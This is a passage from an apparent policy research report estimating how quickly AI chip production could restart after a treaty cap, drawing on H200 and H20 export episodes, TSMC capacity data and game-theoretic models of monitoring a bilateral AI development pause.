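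Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of the chips kept outside mainland China. The companies could use them in Hong Kong, but it lacked enough suitable data centers and electricity. Nvidia still had about half a million H200s, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*.

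The first chips took more than half a year to reach Chinese buyers, although Nvidia had 700,000 in stock at the start of that period, so manufacturing did not cause the delay. A treaty's formal end could have similarly little effect if national export licenses or import rules stayed in force, so an analyst should start counting the reaction time when buyers can take delivery.

The H200 restart resembles the case in which a cap limits output but the production lines stay ready, because the H200 was a finished design on a proven process and making more of it required no new plant. But press reports do not include the date when the restarted lines delivered their first chips, so the three-month estimate remains untested.

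An earlier episode gave a longer estimate. In April 2025 the US government effectively banned sales of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, then reversed the ban in July. Huang said that restarting the H20's supply chain would take nine months, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). Dunya News reported that after the ban, Nvidia had canceled its reserved capacity and TSMC had switched the lines to other customers' chips. In March 2026, Nvidia instead moved the H200's capacity to another of its own products and could move it back, which probably explains much of the difference between the three-month and nine-month estimates.

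The H200 case is only partly comparable to the end of a worldwide cap on output. It involved one product for one market, at a time when the rest of the industry was running at full speed. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) pointed out that, because supply was short, extra chips for China competed with orders from existing customers. After a worldwide cap, manufacturers might have idle lines and could restart faster, but they would also all be buying wafers, memory and materials at the same time, which Nvidia's suppliers did not face with the H200.

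### What treaty proposals assume about chip production

The draft by Scher and colleagues could produce any of the three illustrated cases. By default, it limits training and lets monitored factories keep making chips. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop until monitoring was in place. The Executive Council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, to prevent a buildup of "excess chip production capacity" that would allow a rapid breakout, meaning an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it.

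A limit on annual output would immediately slow the growth of the chip stock, but it would not slow breakout on its own, because unused lines could return to full output within two to eight months. To slow breakout, the Council would also have to limit the number of qualified lines. The draft's strict rule on selling equipment would help prevent new lines but leave existing ones in place.

The draft treats equipment more strictly than chips because chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. The events of 2023 to 2025 support this reasoning. Most of the extra chips in 2023 came from stocks and other slack, but CoWoS capacity had grown more than eightfold by the end of 2025.

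Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning the world's AI chips and their supply chain, and estimate that a country might then need "a decade or more" to build the AI infrastructure for a breakout. The longest comparable intervals in the recent record are under three years for SK hynix's M15X and a planned four years for TSMC's Tongluo plant. But both companies could buy from a working industry, while the draft's estimate is for one country after the industry has gone. A decade is plausible if toolmakers and wafer fabs have disappeared too, but much less plausible if governments close only the AI lines and leave the fabs that make phone processors.

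Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so anyone is unlikely to invent a way of making AI chips without huge fabs any time soon. That timescale doesn't apply to restarting or expanding a known process, as TSMC's growth since 2023 shows.

Several proposals also rely on chip production staying concentrated enough to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs that inspectors would have to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled data center. TSMC has roughly 90% of the packaging market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints.

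A long shortage makes packaging less concentrated at TSMC. If other packaging firms add as much capacity by the end of 2026 as investors expected, TSMC's share would fall to about 70%. Its true share may be higher, because some of those firms handle only part of the process, but inspectors would have more sites to visit either way.

### A model in which the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one six months behind the other in AI. Both stop improving their AI systems, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it catches up with the paused leader in 12 months. If it waits a year, it has more computing power and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect cheating and respond.

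Monitoring can deter cheating, but it costs money. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. If inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ months available to respond = 0.383 ÷ months available to respond.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and each gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will accept more than *m* = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

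Gan chose these values for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is slower than the growth Gan assumes. If that trend continues, total computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate. The nine-month row below comes from solving Gan's equations with that rate, keeping the six-month lead and 12-month initial catch-up time. The same calculation reproduces Gan's results in the other two rows.

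| Computing power doubles every | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.9 |
| 6 months | 18.9 |
| 9 months | about 27 |

Even nine-month doubling requires chipmakers to keep raising the computing power they ship during the pause. In Gan's main example, total computing power grows almost ninefold by month 18.9. If production stayed at its starting rate, the total would grow only about 3.2-fold, ignoring chips that wear out. A treaty that banned orders for new chipmaking tools would slow growth only gradually, because tools already on order would keep adding capacity for another year or so. A limit on chip output would slow growth much sooner.

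The response times in the model are also shorter than the capacity lag. A government that discovered a secret program would have at most 12 months to respond, but packaging tools ordered that day would not yield their first chips for 14.5 months. It would have to rely on chips it already had or production lines that were ready to run. The country that cheated would face the same limit, so existing chips and idle lines matter more to this kind of breakout than the speed of new construction.

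### How good a guide 2023 to 2025 is

The best reason to trust the measured times is that most stages are physical work. Building a machine, testing a line and packaging a chip would take about as long after a treaty ends as they did after ChatGPT's release. For each of TSMC's four waves of tool orders from April 2023 to March 2024, it took 11 to 15 months to get from the order to chips for sale, even though the waves came at different points in the boom. Many of the same companies would probably also do the work again.

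But all four waves come from one company expanding one process in one boom, so they are not independent tests. The wait for tools also lengthened as orders grew, and the end of a worldwide cap could bring a bigger rush of orders. So the measured times are more reliable for an expansion of similar size than for a much larger one.

The private companies that responded in 2023 doubted the demand would last, so a government that guaranteed to buy the output could act faster. It could remove the 4.5 months before TSMC's first tool order and have all the tools ordered at once, whereas TSMC ordered in installments. Even then, the shortest estimates for the remaining stages in 2023 add up to 7.5 months. To go faster, a government would need tools in storage or lines it could take over from other products. It would have to buy the stored tools before the cap ended, which the treaty might not allow.

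The objection about TSMC's dominance is harder to answer. In 2023 the company had a proven process, trained staff and a nearly finished building, and a country trying to build its own supply chain might have none of these. Even Samsung didn't win Nvidia's approval for its 12-layer HBM3E until September 2025. TSMC's record is still the best available guide to reaction time for the world as a whole, as long as its plants survive the cap, but the measured times are only a lower bound for a country without access to those plants.
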